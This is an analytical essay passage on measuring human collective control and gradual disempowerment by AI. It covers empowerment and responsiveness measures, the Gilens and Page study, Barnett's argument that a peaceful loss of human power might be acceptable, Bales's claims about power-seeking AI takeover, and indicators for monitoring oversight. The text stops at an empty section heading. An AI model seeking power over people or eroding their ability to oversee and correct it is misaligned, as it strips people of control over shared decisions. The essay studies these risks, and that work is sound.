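$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\mathbf{A}$ is the person's sequence of actions and $\mathfrak{E}$ is empowerment. This version of empowerment lets the person react to events along the way and counts the whole trajectory, not just the final state.

$B$ is a floor that depends on individual power, the logarithm of the effective number of goals a person could attain. Suppose there are two goals and the person attains whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time. An observer can guess the goal by looking at which one the person attained, and will be right at least 90 per cent of the time. An inequality due to Robert Fano converts this success rate into a minimum amount of information. For two goals it is $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits. In general, if $I_h$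 is individual power and $e$ is the largest possible error rate, then

$$e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}, \qquad B = \log_2 N - H(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

When $e$ is at least as high as the error rate of a random guess, $B$ is 0. Greater individual power raises the floor on goal revelation. For a person who can attain every goal with certainty, the floor is $\log_2 N$ bits, the maximum possible goal revelation.

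The next quantity, $I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi)$, is the directed information from actions to the trajectory. It is the sum, over all steps, of what each new state reveals about the person's actions so far, beyond what earlier states had already revealed. Ordinary mutual information isn't suitable because it would also include the influence of states on actions, which exists because the person reacts to what happens. Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through actions. Empowerment is at least as large as directed information because it is the maximum directed information over all ways of acting, including the person's actual one.

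Different goals sometimes lead to the same behaviour, which limits how much behaviour can reveal about goals. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the trajectory reveals at most 1 bit about the goal, even if the person carries out each behaviour perfectly. Similarly, a voter may have detailed wishes about schools, taxes and foreign policy, but a vote for one of two parties reveals at most 1 bit about those wishes.

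### Influence over the wrong things, and getting the wrong thing

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two examples of this.

In the first example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. The robot can lock the rooms and give the person a board with seven working switches. The person then has eight choices at each step, flipping one of the switches or doing nothing, so three steps give 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and open the rooms. The person can then enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, so there are thirteen possible trajectories, which give about 3.7 bits.

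A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the switches, although the person would attain none of their goals and goal revelation would be 0. With the rooms open, the person attains every goal and goal revelation is 2 bits. Adding switches can make the empowerment gap as large as we like. A government could do something similar by letting citizens vote on the colour of every bus and postbox while deciding everything else itself.

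In the other example, there are two goals. The person attains whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way whatever the goal was. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the trajectory as often as before. But the person never attains their goal, and the floor $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

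The same can happen to a population. If a machine counted 101 votes and always did the opposite of what the majority wanted, responsiveness would still be 1 bit. The original lamp in the square also has some of this problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each vote yes when they want the lamp on and no when they want it off. The lamp comes on only when their votes differ, so it stays off whenever they both want it on. Responsiveness is 1 bit, but each of them gets their wish only half the time, as they would if the lamp ignored them.

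### From one person to a population

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the chain for one person, and describe this as the base case for an extension to many people who have private goals and share a trajectory. They assume that everyone can see the full state of the world, that the period is finite, that the person has one goal throughout it, and that the robot has an accurate model of how the person would pursue each goal. These assumptions are all harder to defend for a society.

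We can extend part of the chain to a group by treating the list of everyone's goals as one variable and their joint action as another. The proof that empowerment is at least as large as directed information, and directed information at least as large as goal revelation, holds for any number of people choosing the actions. It requires that people's goals affect the world only through their actions, and that empowerment mean joint capacity.

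The floor is harder to extend because it depends on whether people attain their goals, and 101 conflicting wishes can't all be met. Counting the population as successful whenever the majority gets its way doesn't always work, because the majority views on several linked questions may form an impossible combination. We would then need a rule for settling what the population is trying to do, which brings back much of what List and Pettit require of a group agent. Responsiveness doesn't need a group agent only because it doesn't measure whether outcomes are the ones people want.

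Individual floors don't solve this either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor by comparing how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often they would by chance. In the majority vote among 101 people, each voter gets their way about 54 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. This floor is therefore 0.0046 bits, the same as each voter's influence, while the electorate's responsiveness is 1 bit.

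### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without having any influence. If a machine always keeps the lamp on, and Ana and Ben always want it on, they are satisfied every day but have no control over the lamp. The political theorist Brian Barry would call them lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. The more opposition an actor can overcome, the more power it has. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico may get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful.

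Keith Dowding developed this into a test. He defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in the preferences of the other actors. Varying preferences matters because influence can be distinguished from luck only when people disagree, or when they want something that wouldn't have happened anyway.

The same reasoning applies to responsiveness. If people's wishes are correlated with a machine's goals, $I(W;O)$ can be large even when the machine alone decides. To measure influence, we need wishes that vary independently of whatever else affects the outcome. If Ana and Ben wanted the lamp off on randomly chosen days and it always stayed on, responsiveness would be 0.

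Dowding also thought that luck could be systematic. Capitalists, for example, may get what they want without acting because competing parties have reasons of their own to avoid policies that would hurt business. Lukes and Haglund object that calling this luck hides a good deal of power. Investors can hurt a government's chances of re-election just by carrying on their normal business, and how far they can do so varies between capitalist countries because of political choices. Lukes and Haglund add that powerful people often cause the failures of coordination that Dowding attributes to the nature of a group. US law, for example, imposes only mild penalties on companies that break the rules protecting workers who try to form a union.

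Their objection seems right, and it doesn't count against varying preferences. Suppose most voters came to want a policy that investors opposed. If falling investment then made the government abandon the policy, the investors would have power over it, whether or not they meant to influence politics.

A more serious difficulty is that powerful actors can influence what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. Culture forms the preferences that people use to judge culture, so a population losing control of its culture might notice only that its tastes had changed. The paper concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations are inadequate protection, because they depend on people recognising the loss.

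Varying people's wishes solves only part of this problem. Suppose a machine persuades Ana and Ben each morning to want whichever colour it prefers for the lamp. If the machine also sets the lamp, we could detect this by giving them different wishes, because the lamp would still take the machine's colour. But if Ana and Ben set the lamp themselves, it would follow the wishes we gave them, and responsiveness would be 1 bit, even though in practice the machine chooses the colour. As with the bell, we could measure from an earlier time and ask what they would have wanted without the persuasion. That is possible for one lamp and one morning, but nobody knows what a whole people would want if nothing had influenced them.

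### Whose wishes American policy follows

The best-known attempt to measure responsiveness in a real country is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared four theories of who influences policy in the United States. The theories differ on whether influence belongs mainly to average citizens, economic elites, a fairly balanced set of interest groups, or a set of interest groups that favours business.

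Gilens and Page's database, according to The Journalist's Resource, covers the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. For each issue, a national survey had asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change. Gilens and Page used the answers to estimate support among people with a median income, as a proxy for average citizens, and among people richer than 90 per cent of the population, as a proxy for economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

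They then estimated how much each of the three influenced policy with the other two held constant. All three scales run from 0 to 1, so an estimate of 0.5 would mean that going from the lowest level of support to the highest raised the chance of adoption by 50 percentage points.

| Whose support | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
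| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have a good deal of influence when considered alone, but almost none once the preferences of economic elites and interest groups are held constant. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-based interest groups have little or none. In Barry's terms, average citizens often get what they want by luck.

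The conclusion depends heavily on how we treat the agreement between the groups, because the opinions of average citizens and elites had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a typical citizen and a rich citizen each want half of all proposals to pass, and agree on 90 per cent of proposals. If policy always follows the rich citizen, the typical citizen still gets the preferred result 90 per cent of the time, and the mutual information between the typical citizen's wishes and policy is $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits. This is all luck, because once we know what the rich citizen wants, knowing the typical citizen's wishes doesn't help us predict policy any better. This is why Gilens and Page had to hold the other groups' opinions constant.

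But suppose that policy always follows the typical citizen, who therefore has 1 bit of control. Once we know what the rich citizen wants, learning what the typical citizen wants tells us only $H(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits more about policy, because the two usually agree. Holding the rich citizen's opinion constant removes luck from the measure, but here it also removes more than half of the typical citizen's real influence. We can tell which of them policy follows only from the 10 per cent of proposals on which they disagree, so errors in measuring opinion on those proposals can change the result a lot.

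Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin, and that average citizens and elites got their way about equally often when they disagreed. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that a majority of middle-income people and a majority of rich people were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 issues, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those.

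These percentages don't settle the question either, because most proposed changes fail, so a group that opposes a change will usually get its way whether or not it has any influence. Gilens had also found earlier that when support among the two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, policy followed the opinions of the rich and had almost no relation to those of the middle. This is better evidence for his side than the count of wins because it takes into account how strongly each group favoured a change, although it still relies on a minority of the issues.

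Another critic, Peter Enns, argued that average citizens are well represented even if policy follows the rich, as long as the two groups usually want the same thing. Gilens (2015) replied that this "democracy by coincidence" isn't enough, because ordinary people would get what they want only as long as the rich agreed with them. Both could be right, since Enns is concerned with whether people get what they want and Gilens with whether they have any control.

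A policy that followed only the wishes of rich Americans could still have a full bit of responsiveness to the American population, because rich Americans are part of it. The same would be true of a dictatorship, or of a world in which a handful of people owned the machines that decided everything. One remedy is to hold the wishes of a few people constant and vary everyone else's. Holding a dictator's wishes constant lowers responsiveness from 1 bit to 0, while holding constant the wishes of any one of 101 voters who decide by majority lowers it only to 0.995 bits.

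## Whether a collective loss matters if nobody is worse off

Enns and Gilens disagreed about whether ordinary Americans lose anything by lacking control over policy, as long as policy gives them what they want. The same question arises for humanity. If machines took over every shared decision and left each person's private life as it was, humanity's joint control would fall a long way, but it isn't obvious that anyone would have reason to complain.

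### The argument from legal protection

In a January 2025 EA Forum comment on the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. "Compared to the collective power of all other humans combined, you are extremely weak," he wrote. The rest of the world could easily kill you or take your possessions, but you probably don't live in fear of this, because society maintains laws that protect you. Barnett thinks similar laws could protect people from AI systems that were collectively much stronger than they were. People who could no longer earn a wage would live off their property, as many retired people do now.

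The majority vote strengthens this argument. In an electorate of a million, someone who loses their half a millionth of a bit of influence over the result, but keeps their home, friends, savings and legal rights, would hardly notice the loss. If a population's power depends only on the power of its members, as Heitzig and Potham's individualism axiom requires, it is hard to see how a million such losses could add up to a disaster.

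Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked whether AI systems would manage capital better than people and so end up owning all of it. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, which grows by 3 per cent a year for people and 5 per cent for AI systems. After a century, people would own only 13 per cent of the total, but they would be 19 times as rich as at the start. Whether they would live better depends on what the money could buy. Land and other things in fixed supply might cost far more if richer AI systems were also bidding for them.

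### Power to do things and power over people

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) draws a distinction that helps to state Barnett's claim. It separates power *to* do things, such as building a good life, from power *over* other people, roughly the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. One party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain too. But whenever one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is to that extent disempowered.

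AI systems could therefore gain power over people without reducing people's power to do things. Bales gives the example of an AI system that becomes wealthy and directs human labour by paying for it, which might even help its employees build the lives they want. It could protect itself by denying people a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. In a more extreme example, AI systems control the rest of the galaxy but leave people most of the Earth's resources. People could then flourish on Earth without having a say in the broadest direction of civilisation. Bales calls the loss of that say disenfranchisement, and the loss of power to build a decent life incapacitation. In Bales's terms, Barnett claims that disenfranchisement need not lead to incapacitation.

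Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks what else must hold for people to be radically disempowered. He lists ten claims on which the case mainly relies:

- On goals, some AI systems will pursue goals, and some of those goals will be broad, covering long periods and large scales. People won't control the goals well enough to keep them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.
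- On ability, some of these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them a good deal of power.
- On circumstances, there will be a stage at which AI systems can overpower people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Force will serve them better than trade, and they will seek power in settings where their gain is someone else's loss.

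Bales doesn't think all ten claims must be true, or that disempowerment would be certain if they were. He considers the evidence for them speculative and the question unsettled. He deliberately leaves out the slower route, in which the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape. Several of the claims, such as the one about force, matter much less on that route, so doubts about them only partly defend Barnett's position.

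### Options at someone else's discretion

Republicans in Pettit's tradition would say that people in Barnett's future are worse off. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employee whose employer could fire them for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The employee can say anything, but only because the employer allows it, and Pettit thinks this isn't freedom. He accepts that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the group's members. So he can agree with the individualist that only individual losses count, and still hold that each individual has lost something.

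Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this view to a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people. It might treat us well, but we would still be like a kind owner's pets, with no way to resist if it changed its mind.

This reply depends on the premise Schmidt applied to Cohen's locked room, that power over someone reduces their freedom even if nobody uses it. If we accept this premise, we should count bits differently. Suppose the lamps at Ana's and Ben's homes run on mains power, which goes off only if both of them vote to cut it. By voting to keep the power, Ana can guarantee that her lamp will be on, and she can also guarantee that it will be off, so she has 1 bit. Then a machine takes over the mains and always leaves the power on. Ana can still turn her lamp on and off, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. But she can no longer guarantee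 that the lamp will be on, because the machine could cut the power. If we count only the outcomes she can guarantee, she has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

If there were a 1 per cent chance each day that the machine would cut the power without warning, Ana's empowerment would fall only to about 0.96 bits. But measured by what she can guarantee, she would still lose the whole bit. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that protection must hold up whatever the powerful party might come to want, however unlikely the change. Probability still matters to them, since they accept that no protection is perfect and want it to be as reliable as possible in each such scenario.

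Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that nobody could meet this standard while living among people who might act together against them. Ingham and Lovett set out to answer this objection. Simpson's example is a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. Simpson thinks this slave depends on goodwill just as a slave with one kind master does. This turns Barnett's point against republicans. If we tolerate this dependence on our neighbours, dependence on AI systems may be no different in kind.

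Ingham and Lovett answered that strangers usually couldn't coordinate even if they wanted to. Pettit also distinguishes bodies that make plans from teams that can only follow existing ones. A state can form a new plan for almost any situation. The people of a democracy can act together only where the constitution has given them a plan in advance, such as voting or challenging a law. They can therefore keep the state in check without being able to act together against any citizen they please.

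If this answer works, a lot depends on whether AI systems would be more like a society or a company. Barnett compares them to society in general, a large number of separate parties living under a common law. That comparison is reasonable if AI systems have different aims and find it as hard as we do to agree on a plan against someone. If they could agree on new plans as easily as the managers of a company, people would depend on something close to a single will, and our safety among our neighbours would be little evidence of our safety among AI systems.

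Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. He notes that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist. He then imagines that luxury corrupts humanity, which sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI system that can overrule people stops them. Luck thinks this future is better than one in which the AI system can't act against human interests, so we should want to be free only to the extent that the right kind of agent could still intervene for the right reasons. He compares such an agent's power with that of parents over children, though he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

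Luck's example convincingly shows that some losses of freedom are worth accepting, but not that they aren't losses. The republican reply has a more serious limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans tend to hold that only agents can dominate. People could lose control without falling under anyone's will, as Ana and Ben did when a timer took over their lamp. So the reply applies better to an AI takeover than to the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

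### Who keeps the protections in force

Another reply starts from Barnett's own claim that society as a whole coordinates to maintain the laws that protect each of us. This coordination is a form of joint control, and people would lose it. At present, the police officers, judges and voters who uphold the law against murder all want its protection themselves. People would also lose the protection of being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," their co-author David Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Turner asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat.

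Writing human control into law would not help much either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of central banks, which are independent but remain under control partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a far more capable system would be of little use to people who could not exercise it in practice.

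The premise here is that protections last only while the people they protect can defend them, or while those in charge need those people. Taken literally, this is false, because young children and people with severe disabilities have legal protection, though they can't defend it and most employers don't need their work. They keep it because people with power care about them. A more defensible premise is that protections last only while someone with enough power wants them to.

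With that premise, the dispute returns to Bales's question about what AI systems would want. Barnett's defenders could argue that AI systems with different aims would need property law to deal with one another, and would hesitate to weaken it by robbing humans. But legal systems have made exceptions for particular groups before. In the American South, courts reliably enforced slave owners' property rights for generations while denying that slaves had any, so the owners' need for secure property did not protect the people they owned.

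### Governing together

A third reply holds that deciding things together has value in itself. Suppose a machine replaces a town council and makes exactly the decisions the council would have made, so the townspeople have the same parks, taxes and private options as before. Anyone who thinks the townspeople have still lost something accepts the premise of this reply, because the only thing missing is their part in the decisions.

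Support for this premise is surprisingly hard to find in theories of democracy. Niko Kolodny thinks our basic complaint is against ranking below other people. As Pettit describes his view, democracy helps by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another. It seems to follow that if a machine ruled everyone alike, nobody would rank below anybody else, and all would be equal in having no influence. Kolodny would have a complaint only if some people controlled the machine.

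So defenders of the reply need to say that having influence is valuable, not just having as much of it as others do. Barnett's side can point to the aristocracy, which lost influence as a class during the industrial revolution. Barnett notes that we generally don't regard this as a bad thing, partly because individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and partly because most other people gained. No doubt many aristocrats valued ruling for its own sake, but few people now think this was a reason to keep them in power.

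The obvious response is that aristocrats ruled over others, while a self-governing people rules itself. This works if only humans matter morally. Barnett thinks that AI systems may also have interests that matter morally, in which case humans who insisted on making every decision in a shared world would be ruling over others too. Bales sensibly limits this conclusion. If such AI systems already existed in large numbers, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that we should want to create them. Until we do, the loss of self-government is still a reason against creating them.

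### Groups that lost political control

Historical evidence bears on whether protections survive when a group can no longer defend them politically. Barnett's critics should be less worried if groups have often kept their liberties for generations after losing political control, and Barnett should be more worried if they usually haven't. This evidence can't settle the whole question, though. Pettit thinks a kind master's slave is unfree however long the kindness lasts, and the value of governing together doesn't depend on what happens to private liberties.

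Washington, D.C., is a case in Barnett's favour. In 1874 Congress abolished the city's partly elected government and soon put it permanently under commissioners appointed by the President. Residents couldn't vote for President until 1964 or elect a mayor and council until 1974. Throughout that century they had the same constitutional rights to free speech, property and trial by jury as other Americans. Even so, the city's schools were racially segregated until 1954, and in the 1950s a federal redevelopment scheme forced more than 20,000 people, most of them black, out of the Southwest quarter. But cities with elected governments also segregated schools and cleared neighbourhoods, so the lack of a vote may have made little difference.

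Black citizens in the Southern states fared much worse. In 1898 Louisiana adopted a constitution that restricted voting through literacy and property tests, with an exemption that mainly helped white men. The number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Black residents formally kept their other rights under the federal Constitution, including the equal protection of the laws, but New Orleans stopped offering black children public schooling beyond the fifth grade in 1900 and didn't open a public high school for them until 1917. In Mississippi, only qualified voters could sit on juries, so disenfranchisement also kept black people off juries in the courts that were supposed to protect them.

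In 1903, Jackson Giles, a black citizen of Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register black voters, and the majority refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that relief from a great political wrong had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches of the federal government. The people who most needed protection would therefore have had to win it through the political process that had shut them out.

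We can't attribute all of this to the loss of the vote. Black Southerners faced violence and segregation before the new constitutions, and the people who took away their votes were already hostile to them. But Congress, which governed Washington, answered to voters elsewhere who had the same constitutional rights as the city's residents and an interest in keeping them. The difference fits the premise that protections last while someone with enough power wants them to. It also makes Washington a weak precedent for humanity as a whole, because if everyone lost control at once, there would be no voters elsewhere with the power to preserve those rights.

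## Estimating collective control in a real society

If people's protections last only while someone with enough power wants them to, people have a practical reason to notice a loss of joint control early. We can work out every figure for Ana, Ben and their lamps by hand, because we know what each of them can do and what would happen. Nobody has this information for a town, which would include the probability of each outcome for every combination of everyone's actions. If each of eight billion people had only two options, the number of combinations would have about 2.4 billion digits. Any estimate for a real society has to leave most of this information out, and what it leaves out can change the answer.

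### Which outcomes to count

If we record only the three lamps, Ana and Ben's joint capacity falls from 3 bits to 2 when the machine takes over the lamp in the square. If we also record whether each of them has the blinds up or down at home, it falls from 5 bits to 4. With a hundred such details instead of two, it would fall from 103 bits to 102, and the pair would seem to have lost less than 1 per cent of its control instead of a third.

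The loss is 1 bit in every case, so it is safer to compare the same list of outcomes at both dates and report the change in bits than to report the level or the percentage. But this works only if the trivial details stay the same. If the machine that takes the shared lamp also gives each neighbour a second lamp at home, joint capacity rises from 3 bits to 4 and the takeover looks like a gain.

We could prevent this by scoring each public matter separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. But separate scores don't measure control over combinations. Suppose a town could build a school, a clinic, both or neither, and then loses the power to build both. It can still choose whether to have either one, considered alone, so each matter scores 1 bit before and after. Its control over the two together falls from 2 bits to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. A monitor would therefore need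 to score combinations of matters as well as single ones.

The choice of outcomes seems to matter even in a simulated flock. Shah and colleagues' flock split into two opposing streams. An earlier flock by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent tried to keep as many different future views open as possible, stayed together and faced the same way. Shah and colleagues compare the two and conclude that the choice of sensor matters, though the models also differ in other ways.

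To estimate collective control in a country, someone has to choose which outcomes to count. Gilens and Page used policy changes that national surveys had asked about, which is reasonable but leaves out anything pollsters didn't ask about. Whoever chooses the outcomes can also hide a loss of control by leaving out the outcomes it affects.

### Which groups to count

A village of 300 people has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible coalitions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no measure can score them one by one. When everyone has an equal vote, however, all coalitions of the same size have the same power, so a measure needs to score only 301 sizes. Researchers may therefore be tempted to measure only groups that belong to an institution with known rules, such as an electorate, a parliament or a union.

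Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take roughly this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision, are distributed. They also propose tracking the size and membership of minimal decisive coalitions, which would stop being decisive if they lost any member. The report describes three ways that AI could reduce people's power: by replacing people who make decisions, by gaining decision-making power alongside them, and by choosing which options reach them.

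Suppose 101 people decide by majority, so any 51 of them can secure a result. If AI systems get 50 votes as well, a majority is 76 of the 151 votes, and 76 people would have to agree to be sure of winning. With 100 AI votes, all 101 people would have to agree. With 101 AI votes, people could not secure any result without help from an AI system, even if they all agreed. The number of people needed to secure a result is easy to calculate, and tracking it would show people losing control well before they lost it completely.

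The size of the smallest coalition that can determine an outcome is less useful if we ignore who belongs to it. When the state of a shared lamp depends on the parity of two neighbours' votes, Ana and Ben can determine it together. If a machine gets a third vote, all three must act together to determine the lamp's state. If the machine then takes over entirely, it can do so alone. The smallest coalition goes from two members to three to one, while the neighbours' control only declines.

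Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This description fits a machine that decides everything, but also a human dictator, or a council of ten people who must all agree to change anything. So a monitor would have to look at who is in the coalition as well as the structure.

A larger drawback of selecting groups by institution is that some of the most important groups have no institution. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of the women in Iceland stopped work for a day, both at home and in their jobs. As a group they had no constitution or voting rule, so a list of institutions would have left them out. Voting rules also stay the same when decisions move elsewhere, so a monitor would have to track which matters still come to a vote.

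### Power that nobody uses

People's power is hard to infer from their behaviour, because records show what they did, not what they could have done.

A successful strike is some of the best evidence of a group's collective control. Iceland's parliament passed a law on equal rights for women and men the year after a strike by Icelandic women. If the strike caused this, the women already had the power to bring it about before they went on strike. This sets a minimum for their control, since we don't know what else they could have achieved.

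A failed strike is weaker evidence of how much control workers have, because it may have failed through bad timing or poor planning. The absence of strikes is weaker still. Workers may not strike because they are content, afraid or unable to organise, or because they are so strong that employers concede before a strike begins. The number of strikes could therefore be low for both the weakest groups and some of the strongest.

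Referendums have the same ambiguity. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures collected within 100 days force a popular vote on a new federal law. Most laws never face one, but the power can still matter because legislators who expect a challenge can change a bill in advance. Here we learn more from the rules than from the votes, but the rules don't determine what happens after a vote. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout, and eight days later their government agreed to a new programme that was widely considered at least as harsh. Voters could decide the result of the referendum, but this gave them little control over the terms.

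These examples help us estimate what people could do in the conditions of the time. But a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' work. If machines now did the work that Icelandic women did in 1975, the record from that year would overstate the women's current power. So evidence from past mobilisations is least reliable after the change we want to detect.

### Compared with what, and over how long

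How much control a society has lost depends on the baseline. Imagine a town whose residents decided 40 of every 100 public matters in 1950, when a mining company ran most of the rest. They decided 70 in 2020 and 60 in 2030, after the council had adopted AI systems. Without those systems, they would have decided 75 in 2030. The 2030 figure is therefore 20 higher than in 1950, 10 lower than in 2020, and 15 lower than it would have been without AI. We need the last comparison to judge the effect of AI, but it is the only one nobody can observe.

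Collective control may already be weak when measurement starts. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. An essay on the EA Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that if this is measured wrongly, everything that follows needs re-examination, including the proposed remedies. If Gilens and Page are right, average Americans already had little independent influence over federal policy before 2002, so monitoring from that baseline would show little influence left for AI to take. AI could still do harm by making the situation harder to reverse.

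Measuring control over different time horizons can help separate reversible losses from permanent ones. Suppose a council lets an AI contractor plan its bus routes and can cancel the contract with a year's notice. Within the next month, the council has no control over the routes, but within two years it has as much as before. If the people who know how to plan routes then retire and nobody replaces them, its two-year control also drops to zero, although the contract hasn't changed.

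Boudreaux describes this danger in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). People could fail to regain control because they have lost the skills, because AI systems are too costly to remove, or because the systems would have to agree to give power back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A council could do this by planning the buses itself for a week each year. This drill would also give direct evidence of unused power, which ordinary records rarely contain.

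*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting, or long-term studies of the same systems, might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects. But the paper argues that researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even if they consider only military systems. Forecasts that extend a smooth trend would also be least reliable near a tipping point, where a small further change makes the loss of control hard to undo.

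### What researchers have proposed to track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic indicators include AI's share of national income (counted separately from the shares of labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI and how far people depend on AI for relationships. The political ones include AI's role in law and policy, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

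Most of these could be estimated from company accounts, surveys and public records, but they measure AI's participation rather than people's loss of control. A long law, for example, may reflect lobbying by accountants. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. The same problem affects indicators of how much work people hand over to AI, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes as a first step towards slowing the process. It is useful to know that AI has replaced thousands of call-centre workers, but we still wouldn't know who decides how the call centre treats its customers.

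Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These measures are closer to control, though overrides are hard to interpret. If two offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 10, both have an override rate of 1 per cent. But the AI may have made 10 mistakes in the first office, all of which the staff caught, and 100 in the second, where they caught only 10. The forum post suggests telling such offices apart by sending reviewers cases they ought to reject. Of 50 planted cases, the first office should catch nearly all and the second about five. One reader replied that oversight can also fail because an institution responds slowly, or avoids responding for fear of liability, and planted cases would miss some of these failures. In June 2026, RAND was still developing its "agency audits", which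 would assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

*Memetic Capture* proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for each jurisdiction. It is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people create, how far people rather than AI decide what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's cultural output is. Operators of AI systems with a large cultural reach would supply part of the data in quarterly reports, and they have an interest in the result. Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights, so two countries' totals might not be comparable.

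Averaging the scores can also hide a loss in one of them. With equal weights, if the score for human creation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the diversity score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the index doesn't change. The paper therefore requires a review when any one score falls by more than a set amount within 12 months, but a slower decline would never trigger one. If the limit were 0.05, human creation could fall by 0.04 a year, from 0.9 to 0.5 in ten years, without a review. The diversity score also compares AI's output with the diversity of human culture in the same place, so it would rise if human culture became more uniform, even if AI's output stayed the same.

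Some researchers have collected large-scale data instead of proposing an index. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are giving up their own judgement. In some conversations, assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved people's values, and users seemed to follow them word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user became more common over time in the data from user feedback. The researchers aren't sure why, and people who send feedback may differ from those who don't. These data are of limited use for estimating joint control, because the study deliberately focuses on one kind of individual disempowerment that is practical to measure.

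Governments' policies are easier to observe. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and includes human oversight among its indicators. According to its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index assesses whether governance measures exist and what they are like, but not whether they work or how AI affects democratic governance. A country with an excellent oversight law could therefore score well even if its officials approve everything.

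Broader democracy data offer a longer baseline. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) uses a dataset covering 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, with over 600 attributes of democracy and contributions from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* describes a smaller dataset, built from 154 indicators, that covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2024 and gives no single score for democracy. Avoiding a single score seems sensible for collective control too, since a total would hide which kind of control had changed. Neither dataset alone could show whether citizens had lost influence to AI or to an ordinary autocrat, but without such a record it would be hard to tell a new decline from an old one.

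### An experiment with three measures

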